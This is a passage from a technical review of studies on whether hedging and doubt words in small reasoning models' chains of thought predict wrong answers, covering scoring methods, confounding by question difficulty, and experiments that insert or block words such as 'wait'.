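The researchers also measured each trace's hedging rate, the share of its sentences that contain an expression from a fixed list of hedges. On Omni-MATH, the correlation between this rate and accuracy was −0.24 for R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was −0.10 for R1 and −0.04 for Claude, and Claude's figure could be due to chance. Even the strongest correlation, −0.24, accounts for about 6% of the variation in whether answers are right. The correlations are probably weak partly because the list includes "should", "would" and "mainly", which often appear in routine statements such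 as "the total should be 12".

A much shorter list worked better. The researchers predicted that an answer was wrong whenever its trace contained any of the five words most strongly linked to errors. They scored this rule with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The rule scored 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on Humanity's Last Exam, while a cut-off on stated confidence scored 0.065 and 0.085. The researchers chose the five words using these same two benchmarks, so the rule would probably do somewhat worse on new questions.

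R1 is many times larger than any small model, and Anthropic has not published Claude's size, so these numbers don't carry over to small models. R1's distillations probably do share its vocabulary of doubt, because they were trained on its traces. Words of doubt still predicted errors on Humanity's Last Exam, where trace length did not. That may matter for small models because they often face questions that are mostly too hard for them.

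### Setting hedges against checks

After writing "maybe", a model can check the point or move on. A count of hedges doesn't distinguish these cases. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) introduces a score that does, by dividing the number of hedges by the number of checks.

The method needs a list of markers for uncertainty and another for testing an answer. To start the lists, the researchers asked four language models, five times each, for 50 words that people use when they are unsure and 50 that they use when they are testing an answer. They kept a word if it appeared in at least three of the five replies from at least three of the four models.

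The researchers then ran the remaining words through an embedding model, which turns each word or phrase into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that similar meanings get similar vectors. They kept the ten words closest to the centre of each group. The hedging words include "possibly", "maybe" and "probably", and the checking words include "check", "verifying" and "recheck".

Next, the method adapts the lists to the model under study. It takes 90 of the model's traces, with no information about which ones led to right answers, and collects every phrase of one to three words that occurs in at least nine of them. For each phrase $g$ it computes

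$$\Delta(g) = \cos(g, c_{\text{verify}}) - \cos(g, c_{\text{hedge}})$$

where $c_{\text{verify}}$ and $c_{\text{hedge}}$ are the average vectors of the two starting lists, and $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For Qwen3-4B, a phrase became a verification marker if $\Delta$ was above 0.17 and a hedge marker if $\Delta$ was below −0.20. The method discarded everything in between.

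If a trace contains $h$ hedge markers and $v$ verification markers, its score is

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{h}{v+1}$$

A higher ratio is meant to indicate a greater risk of error. Adding 1 to $v$ avoids dividing by zero when a trace contains no checks.

| Hedges | Checks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 6 ÷ 3 = 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1 |
| 0 | any number | 0 |

The invented trace about pens, with one "maybe" and one "let me verify", would score 0.5.

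The ratio depends on length much less than a plain count does. If a trace with 6 hedges and 2 checks became twice as long in the same style, it would have 12 hedges and 4 checks, but the ratio would rise only from 2 to 2.4. This is an advantage because Althoubi found that a plain hedge count in Qwen3-8B had no predictive value once length was accounted for. But Pandey and colleagues don't report the same test for their ratio.

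The full SELFDOUBT score also uses the model's stated confidence, $V$, which the prompt requests as a percentage. To put the ratio and the percentage on a common scale, the method expresses each as a number of standard deviations from that model's average, written $z$:

$$\text{score} = z(-\text{ratio}) + z(V)$$

A high score here means the answer is more likely to be right. Suppose a model's ratios average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its stated confidence averages 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points. A trace with a ratio of 1 and a confidence of 85% scores 1 − 1 = 0. A trace with a ratio of 2 and the same confidence scores −1 − 1 = −2.

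Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three benchmarks: 300 reasoning puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects and offers ten options per question. They compared their scores with several others, including semantic entropy, which samples ten answers to a question and measures how much their meanings differ. The table gives the AUROC for the two small models.

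| Model and benchmark | Ratio | Trace length | Stated confidence | Ratio and confidence | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, BIG-Bench Hard | 0.733 | 0.649 | 0.667 | 0.747 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.812 | 0.777 | 0.633 | 0.808 | 0.751 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 0.802 | 0.667 | 0.639 | 0.768 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3-14B, BIG-Bench Hard | 0.746 | 0.524 | 0.785 | 0.799 | 0.727 |
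| Qwen3-14B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.707 | 0.736 | 0.655 | 0.736 | 0.733 |
| Qwen3-14B, MMLU-Pro | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.747 | 0.828 | 0.797 |

In Qwen3-4B, the ratio alone beat length and stated confidence on all three benchmarks, and it matched or beat semantic entropy with about a tenth of the compute. Adding stated confidence helped on BIG-Bench Hard but lowered the AUROC on the other two, because this model's stated confidence was a weak signal. Qwen3-14B's stated confidence was more informative, and combining it with the ratio beat the ratio alone every time.

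Some of these gaps are too small to trust. With about 200 questions, chance could easily explain the difference between 0.812 and 0.777. Qwen3-4B's scores on MMLU-Pro cover only 225 of the 300 questions, and the missing answers may include some of its failures. Qwen3-14B's scores cover 296.

Over all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, the ratio had an average AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.745 for stated confidence and 0.696 for length. Combining the ratio with confidence raised the average to 0.790. Combining length with confidence, as Devic and colleagues had done, gave 0.775, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedges in final answers, rather than in traces, had an AUROC of only 0.56.

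### Traces without a single hedge

A trace with no hedge markers has a ratio of 0, however many checks it contains. Of the 5,455 traces in the experiment, 1,384 had no hedge markers, and 96.1% of those ended in a right answer, compared with about 80% of all traces. Pandey and colleagues propose accepting answers from such traces automatically, as part of a policy for deciding when to withhold an answer.

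The pooled figure says little about small models, whose traces nearly always contain a hedge.

| Model | Traces without a hedge | Share of its traces | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31 of 722 | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77 of 794 | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 233 of 771 | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 205 of 798 | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 425 of 797 | 53.3% | 98.1% |
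| Grok 4.1 Fast | 406 of 798 | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 775 | 0.9% | 57.1% |

Claude and Grok supplied 60% of the traces without hedges. For these two models and Gemini, the researchers could see only the provider's summary of the reasoning. Unlike a full trace from Qwen3-4B, a summary without hedges may come from reasoning that contained them.

Qwen3-4B answered correctly in 28 of the 31 traces without hedges, giving a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 97% for its accuracy. Even if its true accuracy on such traces were near the top of that range, the absence of hedges would identify fewer than one in twenty of its answers as likely to be right.

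The researchers also re-examined all 54 answers without hedges that the automatic grading had marked wrong. They attributed 30 to faulty answer keys or grading. In some of these, the model wrote "false" where the key had "False", or gave the text of an option instead of its letter. Another 16 came from ambiguous questions on which an expert could defend either answer. Only 8 were clear model errors, including one formatting error in which the model put the number 54 in the answer box instead of an option letter. The models' average stated confidence on these 8 was 97.8%, so asking for confidence would not have caught them.

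Counting only the 8 clear errors raises the accuracy from 96.1% to 99.4%. Counting the ambiguous cases as errors too gives 98.3%. All three of Qwen3-4B's apparent errors were grading problems. Of Qwen3-14B's three, one was a grading problem and two were ambiguous. But one person made all these judgements, and only about answers marked wrong. Wrong answers can also be marked right because of a faulty key, and since the audit didn't cover these, it could only raise the accuracy.

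The audit matters for any study of doubt in small models because, when errors are rare, faulty grading can account for most of the errors in the data. If a count of doubt words fails to predict those errors, the problem may be the grading rather than the count.

### Doubt in traces of similar length

In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 answers to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems from Nemotron-Nano 4B. To separate doubt from length, they split the 960 traces into five equal groups by word count and compared right and wrong traces within each group.

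The software searched the traces for four habits. It detected hedging by words such as "wait", "hmm" and "not sure", abandonment by changes of approach such as "let me try another", and self-contradiction by phrases such as "which is impossible" and "can't be right". It detected recomputation by looking for numbers that appeared at least three times near signs such as "=" and "+".

Recomputation separated right from wrong traces most clearly. Its rate was 1.5 to 3 times as high in wrong traces as in right ones in every length group except the longest. Among the shortest traces, wrong ones had 14.6 instances per 100 words and right ones had 4.9. In the next group, the rates were 9.9 and 5.2. Self-contradiction was also more common in wrong traces, but the gap was smaller and such phrases were rare, at fewer than one per 2,000 words.

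Right and wrong traces both had about 0.5 hedges per 100 words. This agrees with Althoubi's result for Qwen3-8B and suggests that ordinary hedges predict errors largely because wrong traces are longer. Raw counts can mislead. "Alternatively" was more than four times as common in wrong Nemotron traces as in right ones, but in the length-matched comparison, abandonment phrases in general were rare and added little predictive value.

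Traces in each group were of roughly similar length but could come from different problems. A problem that requires trying many cases will lead a model to repeat numbers, and it may also be harder. Recomputation could therefore indicate the kind of problem without predicting which attempts at it fail. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) controlled for question, length and model. Hedges were denser in wrong traces on one of two sets of tasks, with no clear difference on the other.

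### Each model has its own words

Large and small models from the same family hedge in much the same way. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) recorded the probability that the model gave to "Wait", "Therefore" and other possible opening words at each paragraph break in a trace. They averaged these probabilities over each trace, so length alone does not raise a trace's score. They then compared traces with right and wrong answers.

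In the 32-billion-parameter distillation of R1, the average probability of "Wait" was 15.4% in right traces and 25.8% in wrong ones. For "Alternatively" it was 3.7% and 9.0%. "Therefore" was more probable in right traces (4.1%) than in wrong ones (1.6%). The table lists the five openers most strongly linked to each outcome.

| Model | Linked to right answers | Linked to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
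| R1 distillation, 7B | The, Now, Therefore, Let, I | Wait, Alternatively, Hmm, But, In |
| R1 distillation, 14B | Therefore, Let, Now, So, I | Wait, Alternatively, But, In, If |
| R1 distillation, 32B | I, Therefore, The, Let, First | Wait, Alternatively, But, In, If |
| s1.1-32B | Therefore, So, First, Now, Thus | Alternatively, Wait, Given, If, In |
| QwQ-32B | I, Therefore, So, First, Now | This, If, In, The, Alternatively |

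The three distillations of R1 differ in size, but nearly the same openers are linked to wrong answers in each. The lists differ more among the three 32-billion-parameter models, which all descend from the same Qwen2.5 model but were trained differently by their developers. "Wait" is missing from QwQ's list, and "The" is linked to wrong answers in QwQ but to right answers in the R1 distillation of the same size. Training seems to determine which words go with errors, and size seems to matter little.

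Hwang and colleagues pooled questions from AIME, GPQA and MATH-500, so some of the gap for "Wait" may reflect differences in difficulty between these benchmarks.

A similar pattern appears outside mathematics and science tests. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) studied language models that sorted classroom talk into categories. Tentative words such as "might" were more common in wrong reasoning, while "because" and "therefore" were more common in right reasoning.

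Researchers don't agree on which words express doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) used GPT-5 to judge how often various words accompany expressions of uncertainty in four models, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. "Wait" had the highest rate, 73.0%, compared with 32.9% for "maybe". The paper's final list of nine words also includes "check", a verification marker in SELFDOUBT. "Let me check" would therefore count as uncertainty on that list but lower Pandey and colleagues' ratio.

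*TrigReason* (2026) used 960 traces from two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation, to build a list of hesitant phrases. A larger model picked out hesitant steps, software counted the phrases that recurred in them, and the researchers chose the final list by hand.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, built separate phrase lists for each of four models, the smallest an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from a later version of R1. They ranked each model's conversational phrases by how well each predicted whether answers were right, so unlike Pandey and colleagues they needed graded answers. They divided the predictive phrases into confident ones, such as "no mistake" and "that's solid", and uncertain ones, such as "I'm stuck" and "not entirely sure".

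On about 120 competition problems, the balance of uncertain and confident phrases near the end of the 8-billion-parameter model's trace strongly predicted whether its answer was right. The answer was always wrong when uncertain phrases were in the majority, and right 97.6% of the time when confident phrases were in the majority.

To get earlier warnings, the researchers divided each trace into stages, typically 50, and tracked the share of stages so far in which uncertain phrases were denser than confident ones. If uncertain phrases are denser in 7 of the first 10 stages, the score is 0.7. The method flags a trace when the score passes a threshold. It flagged 63.3% of the model's wrong answers and 3.0% of its right ones. Those percentages come from a test with only about 30 wrong answers.

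The results depended on the choice of phrases. With the full lists, the method classified answers as right or wrong with 82.3% accuracy in the 8-billion-parameter model. Keeping only the top-ranked phrases reduced this to 71.5%, and dropping a random half reduced it to 51.1%. The threshold may explain part of these drops, because the researchers set it for the full lists and didn't adjust it for the shorter ones.

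SELFDOUBT has a similar weakness. When Pandey and colleagues varied the cut-offs for admitting phrases from 0.5 to 1.5 times their usual values, the ratio's average AUROC varied by 0.126, and Qwen3 accounted for most of the decline at the extremes. The combined score's AUROC varied by only 0.025. They had set each model's cut-offs by inspection, so the method still needs human judgement, though not graded answers. The subject matter of the 90 traces used to build the phrase lists had much less effect. Switching to a different reasoning benchmark changed the combined score's AUROC by less than 0.01 in both small Qwen3 models.

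### Answer formats, style and timing

Pandey and colleagues tested SELFDOUBT only on questions with an option letter or another short, fixed-form answer. This format may favour the ratio over length, which Althoubi found to be a better signal on open-ended mathematics. The ratio's performance on open-ended mathematics is unknown.

Word counts also depend on style. An instruction to write confidently could remove "maybe" from a trace without preventing any errors, and a model that habitually writes "let me verify" without checking anything would get a low ratio. Pandey and colleagues raise both possibilities but have not tested them. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues note that their list covers only English.

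Further training can change how a marker relates to accuracy. Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-Nano 4B with a method that rewards parts of a trace that lead to a correct intermediate answer and penalizes parts that lead to a wrong one. Average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks was 59.4% with this method, compared with 58.1% for the same model after ordinary Dr. GRPO training. The new method made hedges 14% less dense but phrases of self-contradiction 13% more common, so a reader who treated self-contradiction as a warning sign would have trusted the more accurate model less.

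A model can express doubt even after it has settled on an answer. Hwang and colleagues cut traces off at successive points and measured the probability of the correct answer. In traces that reached the correct answer, this probability tended to jump suddenly, and "wait" appeared both before and after the jump. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compared how sentences open before and after the point where a model settles on its answer. "Wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers both before and after that point, including in Qwen3-14B.

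Doubt can also appear too early to be a response to a mistake. On coding problems, Zhang and colleagues could tell the 8-billion-parameter model's successes from its failures with 97.3% accuracy using the first 2% of each trace. The model has had little chance to go wrong by then, so the early phrases more likely reflect the question than an error in the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their signals may partly reflect how difficult the problems are.

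## Does self-doubt mark a hard question, cause errors or repair them?

Much of the link between self-doubt and wrong answers comes from hard questions, which tend to produce both. When one small model answered each question several times, its traces with self-doubt were about as accurate as those without it. Experiments that add or remove doubt give mixed results. Telling a small model to reconsider can turn wrong answers into right ones, but telling it to doubt every step makes it less accurate. Some models lose little accuracy when software stops them from writing "wait".

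### How hard questions can make doubt look harmful

The lift of a behaviour $b$ is the accuracy of traces that contain it minus the accuracy of traces that don't:

$$\text{lift}(b) = P(\text{right} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{right} \mid b \text{ absent})$$

Nyandwi and colleagues, who introduced the measure, point out that it does not show whether the behaviour affects accuracy. Difficulty alone can produce a large lift. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard one 100 times each. On the easy question, it gets 80% right and expresses doubt in 10% of traces. On the hard one, it gets 30% right and expresses doubt in 90%. Within each question, doubtful traces are just as accurate as the others.

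| Question | Doubtful traces | Of which right | Other traces | Of which right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 8 | 90 | 72 |
| Hard | 90 | 27 | 10 | 3 |
| Both | 100 | 35 | 100 | 75 |

In the pooled data, doubtful traces are right 35% of the time and the others 75%, a lift of −40 points. A within-question comparison takes the difference for each question and then averages these differences. Here it correctly gives a lift of zero.

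Real data can mislead in the same way. For *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), d'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with reinforcement learning on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and a sliding-block puzzle called Rush Hour. They then used GPT-4o to label traces in which the model switched strategies. Across 723,200 traces, the model was right 2.6% of the time when it switched and 16.4% when it didn't. But about 83% of the switches came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved whether or not it switched.

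### Fifteen small models

Nyandwi and colleagues measured lift separately in their eight text models and in the seven that also take images. Each group answered questions from three benchmarks, which gave 15,282 traces in all. GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained any of nine behaviours, including expressing uncertainty, correcting an earlier claim, testing alternatives and "confidence calibration", meaning that the certainty expressed in a trace fits the strength of its reasoning. This last judgement applies to a single trace, whereas ECE measures calibration statistically over many answers.

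| Behaviour | Reasoning models, MATH-500 | Ordinary models, MATH-500 | Lift, text models | Lift, image models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing uncertainty | 43.5% | 8.1% | −13.9 | −16.1 |
| Self-correction | 54.6% | 12.5% | +12.4 | +20.1 |
| Testing alternatives | 42.8% | 12.8% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Confidence calibration | 66.1% | 67.9% | +79.6 | +72.2 |
| Using suitable knowledge | 78.9% | 74.4% | +80.3 | +53.7 |

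Reasoning models expressed uncertainty three to seven times as often as ordinary ones, depending on the benchmark. Text-model traces that expressed uncertainty were right 51.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the rest. The behaviours most strongly associated with right answers were about as common in both kinds of model, so little of the visible deliberation that reasoning training adds is of this kind.

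The same mismatch appeared in a version of Olmo 3 7B trained only to imitate example responses, before any reinforcement learning. It expressed uncertainty in 33.1% of its traces, against 1.0% for its ordinary counterpart, and the lift was −16.3 points. This fits the idea that small models can learn phrases that express doubt by copying them.

Nyandwi and colleagues looked separately at traces in which GPT-4o had found at least one flaw, such as an invalid inference or a misread question. Among these, traces with self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often than traces without it. Doubt may therefore help when it leads to a revision, even though doubt alone doesn't.

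### The same question, eight times

To hold difficulty fixed, Nyandwi and colleagues took 250 MATH-500 problems and sampled eight traces per problem from each of two versions of Qwen3-4B, reasoning and ordinary. Each average includes only problems that have traces both with and without the behaviour. The table gives the average difference in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

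| Behaviour | Reasoning version | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing uncertainty | +0.6 (−2.1 to +3.4) | −9.4 (−16.8 to −2.8) |
| Self-correction | +26.7 (+20.3 to +33.4) | +7.8 (+3.5 to +12.1) |
| Testing alternatives | +4.8 (+1.7 to +8.2) | +2.8 (−3.1 to +8.5) |

In the reasoning version, expressed uncertainty is almost useless for predicting which attempt at a problem will fail, but it is still a mild warning sign in the ordinary version, which rarely expresses doubt. One explanation is that doubt stops being informative once a model has learned to express it routinely.

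Difficulty may not account for the whole change from −13.9 to +0.6, because the first figure covers eight models and three benchmarks, while the second covers one model and one benchmark. Qwen3-4B also got about 88% of these traces right. On any problem it solved all eight times, the difference is zero whatever the traces contain, which pulls the average towards zero. That can't fully explain the +0.6 either, since self-correction had a large difference on the same problems.

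The +26.7 points for self-correction does not prove that correcting oneself repairs errors, because a trace that is already going well may be more likely both to catch a slip and to end correctly. Nyandwi and colleagues say that their comparison controls for the difficulty of the question but not for how well a trace is already going.

In a different small model, changing strategy on mathematics problems was associated with errors, even among attempts at the same problem. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found that Qwen2.5-1.5B was right on 14.4% of mathematics traces with a change of strategy and 32.7% of those without one, a gap of about 18 points. Controlling for the problem and the sampling temperature reduced the gap to about 8 points, so difficulty explained more than half of it. On crosswords, traces with a change of strategy did better before these controls, but afterwards the difference could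 have been due to chance.

Nyandwi and colleagues counted any revised claim, while the other study counted full changes of strategy. In a separate test, revised claims appeared in 83% of Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 traces. Strategy changes appeared in only 2.6% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's mathematics traces. Correcting a multiplication is often routine, but abandoning an approach usually means it has failed. The smaller model was also less skilled, solving only about a third of the problems.

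### Doubt and model size

If doubt mainly marks hard questions, weaker models should express more of it on the same test. Nyandwi and colleagues take their results for Qwen3-VL, a family of models that accept images, as support for this view. On the visual mathematics benchmark MathVista, the share of traces expressing doubt fell from 66.7% at 2 billion parameters to 43.7% at 32 billion. The text-only Qwen3 models behave differently.

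| Parameters | Image models: express uncertainty | Image models: accuracy | Text models: express uncertainty | Text models: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | – | – | 67.1% | 52.6% |
| 1.7 billion | – | – | 53.7% | 71.4% |
| 2 billion | 66.7% | 72.0% | – | – |
| 4 billion | 77.7% | 71.7% | 58.3% | 90.6% |
| 8 billion | 61.7% | 77.0% | 53.4% | 85.1% |
| 14 billion | – | – | 59.7% | 92.3% |
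| 32 billion | 43.7% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 89.4% |

Among text models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the share stays between 53% and 60%, while accuracy on the same MATH-500 problems rises by 21 points with size. The largest model expresses uncertainty slightly more often than the smallest, though it makes far fewer mistakes. How hard a model finds the problems therefore can't be the only thing that affects how often it expresses doubt.

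These labels record only whether a trace contains any doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues) counts words such as "wait" and "perhaps" in responses from the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote "wait" 75% more often than the 14-billion-parameter model and "perhaps" 235% more often. All the distilled models used more such words on harder benchmarks. But responses were also longer from smaller models and on harder problems, so part of the increase comes from length.

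### A judge that knew the answer

Nyandwi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct answer when they used it to label the traces. This matters most for confidence calibration, whose lift of almost 80 points is suspiciously high. When GPT-4o is shown that an answer is wrong, it may be more likely to label the reasoning weak and any confidence in it misplaced. The label could then partly restate whether the answer was right.

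The counts suggest that this happened. The text models gave about 3,160 wrong answers and expressed uncertainty in the traces for about 970 of them. The paper counts being unsure when the reasoning is weak as good calibration, so many of these traces should have qualified. But GPT-4o applied the good calibration label to only about 20 wrong answers in total.

The paper reports several checks on the labels. Three other models labelled 600 of the traces, and their agreement with GPT-4o on confidence calibration was moderate to high. A manual review of 120 traces confirmed 95.1% of GPT-4o's decisions on six main behaviours. The ranking of behaviours held when the researchers flipped up to 20% of the labels at random. But several judges can share a bias, and random flips don't simulate a bias that always favours right answers.

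A more informative check uses right answers that GPT-4o marked as lucky guesses because the reasoning behind them was wrong. Among text models, only 3.4% of these had the confidence calibration label, compared with 95.9% of traces with sound reasoning, so the label doesn't simply mark right answers. But the same judge decided which answers were lucky and which reasoning was sound, after seeing the correct answer.

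Nyandwi and colleagues also trained probes on Qwen3-4B's internal activations to predict the labels. Among right answers alone, the probe for confidence calibration had an AUROC of 0.771, so that label corresponds to something inside the model beyond whether the answer was right. They had too few labelled wrong answers to run the same test on those.

None of these checks hid the correct answer from the judge, so seeing it may still have biased the labels, and the +80 points may be far too high. The finding about expressed uncertainty is more reliable, because phrases like "I'm not sure" are visible in the text whatever the answer. It also agrees with the word counts of Lee and colleagues, who found hedges equally dense in right and wrong Nemotron traces of similar length. The self-correction finding falls between the two, because a judge given the correct answer may be more likely to label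 a change of mind a correction when the final answer is right.

### Damaging a trace to see whether doubt follows

Editing traces can show what triggers doubt, which sampling them can't do. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata took traces that ended in the right answer, generated by nine models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and edited them partway through. Some edits added a wrong step, a false fact or a correct step written by another model. Others filled a step with random characters, or replaced it with a Wikipedia passage or the opening of an unrelated trace. One paraphrased the whole trace up to that point. Each model then continued each of its own edited traces eight times.

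A language model classified each of the 20 sentences after an edit as doubtful or not, and its labels agreed closely with those of human readers. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after an edit, most of all when the inserted text was wrong or irrelevant, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Expressions of doubt are therefore at least partly a response to what the reasoning model has just read, not just a habit of style. Doubt was also slightly more common in traces that went on to reach the right answer.

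The response can also follow a correct step. When the researchers inserted a correct step by another model, the unfamiliar wording was enough to make the 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation begin its next sentence with "Wait" before accepting the step.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It removed most of the hedging, and the models continued in the more assertive style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of the sentences that followed. On mathematics, it also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. Responses from the 7-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter R1 distillations became about 60% shorter, while those from an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model became more than three times as long. von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover, but paraphrasing changed the style of the whole earlier trace, not just the amount of doubt.

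The researchers then added "Wait" right after each edit on a set of logic problems. They counted a model as recovered if at least five of its eight continuations were right. The table shows the average change in recovery rate across the nine models, in percentage points.

| Edit | Edit 10% of the way through | Edit 90% of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of an unrelated trace | +20.5 | +6.7 |
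| Wikipedia passage | +3.2 | +1.4 |
| Paraphrase | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Random characters | +2.2 | +0.7 |
| False fact | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| Wrong step | +0.9 | +0.6 |

"Wait" helped a great deal when a model had strayed onto another topic, but hardly at all when the trace contained a plausible mistake. The models usually recovered from wrong steps anyway, which left little room for improvement. The researchers kept only problems that every model could solve, so the experiment doesn't show whether "wait" helps with problems near the limit of a small model's ability.

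### Telling a model that it may be wrong

An informal experiment gave more encouraging results. In *Self Doubt Interventions on Chain-of-Thought*, the blogger martianlantern tested R1 distillations with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. After each model had finished a trace in numbered steps, the blogger inserted the line "Wait! I seem to have made a mistake." at an early, middle or late point, let the model continue from there, and then forced it to give an answer.

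The smallest model improved most, from about 58–59% to around 70%, although the write-up also gives the gain as 15% to 18%. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from the mid-70s to the high 70s, and the 14-billion-parameter model from the low 80s to the high 80s. The line also made the traces longer, especially when it came near the end.

The experiment compared the insertion only with no insertion, so any sentence that made the models keep working might have had the same effect. Inserting a neutral line such as "Let me continue" would have tested this. The write-up also gives no error margins. The experiment does show that inserting an admission of error, whether or not the model had made a mistake, need not do harm on easy problems.

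d'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran a larger version of this test. After their 1.5-billion-parameter model had answered a question, they asked again with an added cue telling it to reconsider and think step by step. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The cue turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones, out of 320,000 pairs. Accuracy on crosswords rose by only 0.45 points. The gains were larger where the model's next-token probabilities had been more spread out in the first attempt. Simply drawing another answer wouldn't raise the average, so the mathematics gain isn't luck, but it could come from the instruction to work step by step as much as from the suggestion of a mistake.

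Constant doubt has the opposite effect. Nyandwi and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step and to add caveats even when it was fairly confident.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, normal prompt | Accuracy, constant doubt | Traces expressing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.8% | 80.2% | 55.0% → 97.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 58.4% | 46.3% | 60.2% → 94.4% |
| GPQA | 49.1% | 45.6% | 73.7% → 99.3% |

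The fall on GPQA could be due to chance, but the other two falls are unlikely to be. This is the most direct evidence that doubt can cause errors, although such a broad instruction changes more than how much the model doubts. A single request to reconsider gives the model a reason to redo its work, whereas a rule to doubt everything applies equally to right and wrong steps, so it doesn't help the model find the wrong ones.

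### Blocking "wait"

If models needed expressions of doubt to repair errors, blocking those expressions should make them much less accurate. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) set the probability of 17 words close to zero while the model wrote. The list includes "wait", "hmm", "maybe", "but", "check" and "verify", so it covers both hedges and checks. The table shows two of the models they tested. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus has 14 billion parameters, and Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, which accepts images, uses about 3 billion parameters at a time.

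| Model | Benchmark | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with words blocked | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | AMC 2023 | 90.0% | 96.0% | −28% |
| | AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 69.3% | −26% |
| | AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | −23% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | MMMU | 57.0% | 55.2% | −40% |
| | MathVista | 71.5% | 69.4% | −43% |
| | EMMA-mini | 34.8% | 27.5% | −60% |

The Phi model's accuracy held steady or improved, and its output was about a quarter shorter. Part of its gain may come from finishing more often, because unfinished traces counted as wrong. Kimi lost accuracy on every benchmark, and lost the most on the one where it was already weakest. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports a similar test with a shorter list of words. Accuracy on MATH-500 stayed about the same at all five difficulty levels, and responses were roughly 1,000 tokens shorter.

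Kim and colleagues got a different result with the R1 distillations. Blocking 13 words reduced performance by 19% in the 14-billion-parameter model and by 25% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Their list overlaps with Wang and colleagues' list but adds words such as "perhaps", "might", "sure" and "correct". The Phi and Kimi models had gone through reinforcement learning, while the R1 distillations had learned entirely by imitating traces full of these words. Blocking the words may disrupt an imitated style more than a method refined through trial and error.

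A model can also still express doubt about a step in other words when the tokens "check" and "correct" are blocked, and both groups found examples of this. When accuracy holds up, it may be because the model expresses the same doubt differently. These tests therefore show that some models can do without particular words, but they don't show that reconsidering is unnecessary.

### Does a model need to write its doubts down?

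Kim and colleagues argue that doubt has a function. They divide a trace into procedural information, such as calculations and deductions, and "epistemic verbalization", the expression of uncertainty about the reasoning. After a calculation goes wrong, later steps can follow from it logically and still fail to reach the right answer. The procedural information alone gives the model no signal to go back.

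A model can be confident in its next token while pursuing a wrong solution, so next-token probabilities may not reveal the problem either. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-14B-Base, the entropy of these probabilities fell over the course of a trace in much the same way whether the solution was right or wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model's internal activations may still contain some assessment of how the solution is going. If the model writes "Is that correct?", that assessment becomes part of the text on which every later token depends, and a correction becomes more likely.

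They also give a mathematical version. Let $H_0$ be the model's initial uncertainty about the answer, measured as entropy. Suppose that at every step there is a probability of at least $p$ that expressed doubt reduces this uncertainty by at least $\delta$. Then the expected number of steps before the uncertainty reaches a low level $\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{steps}] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[H_0] - \varepsilon}{p\,\delta}$$

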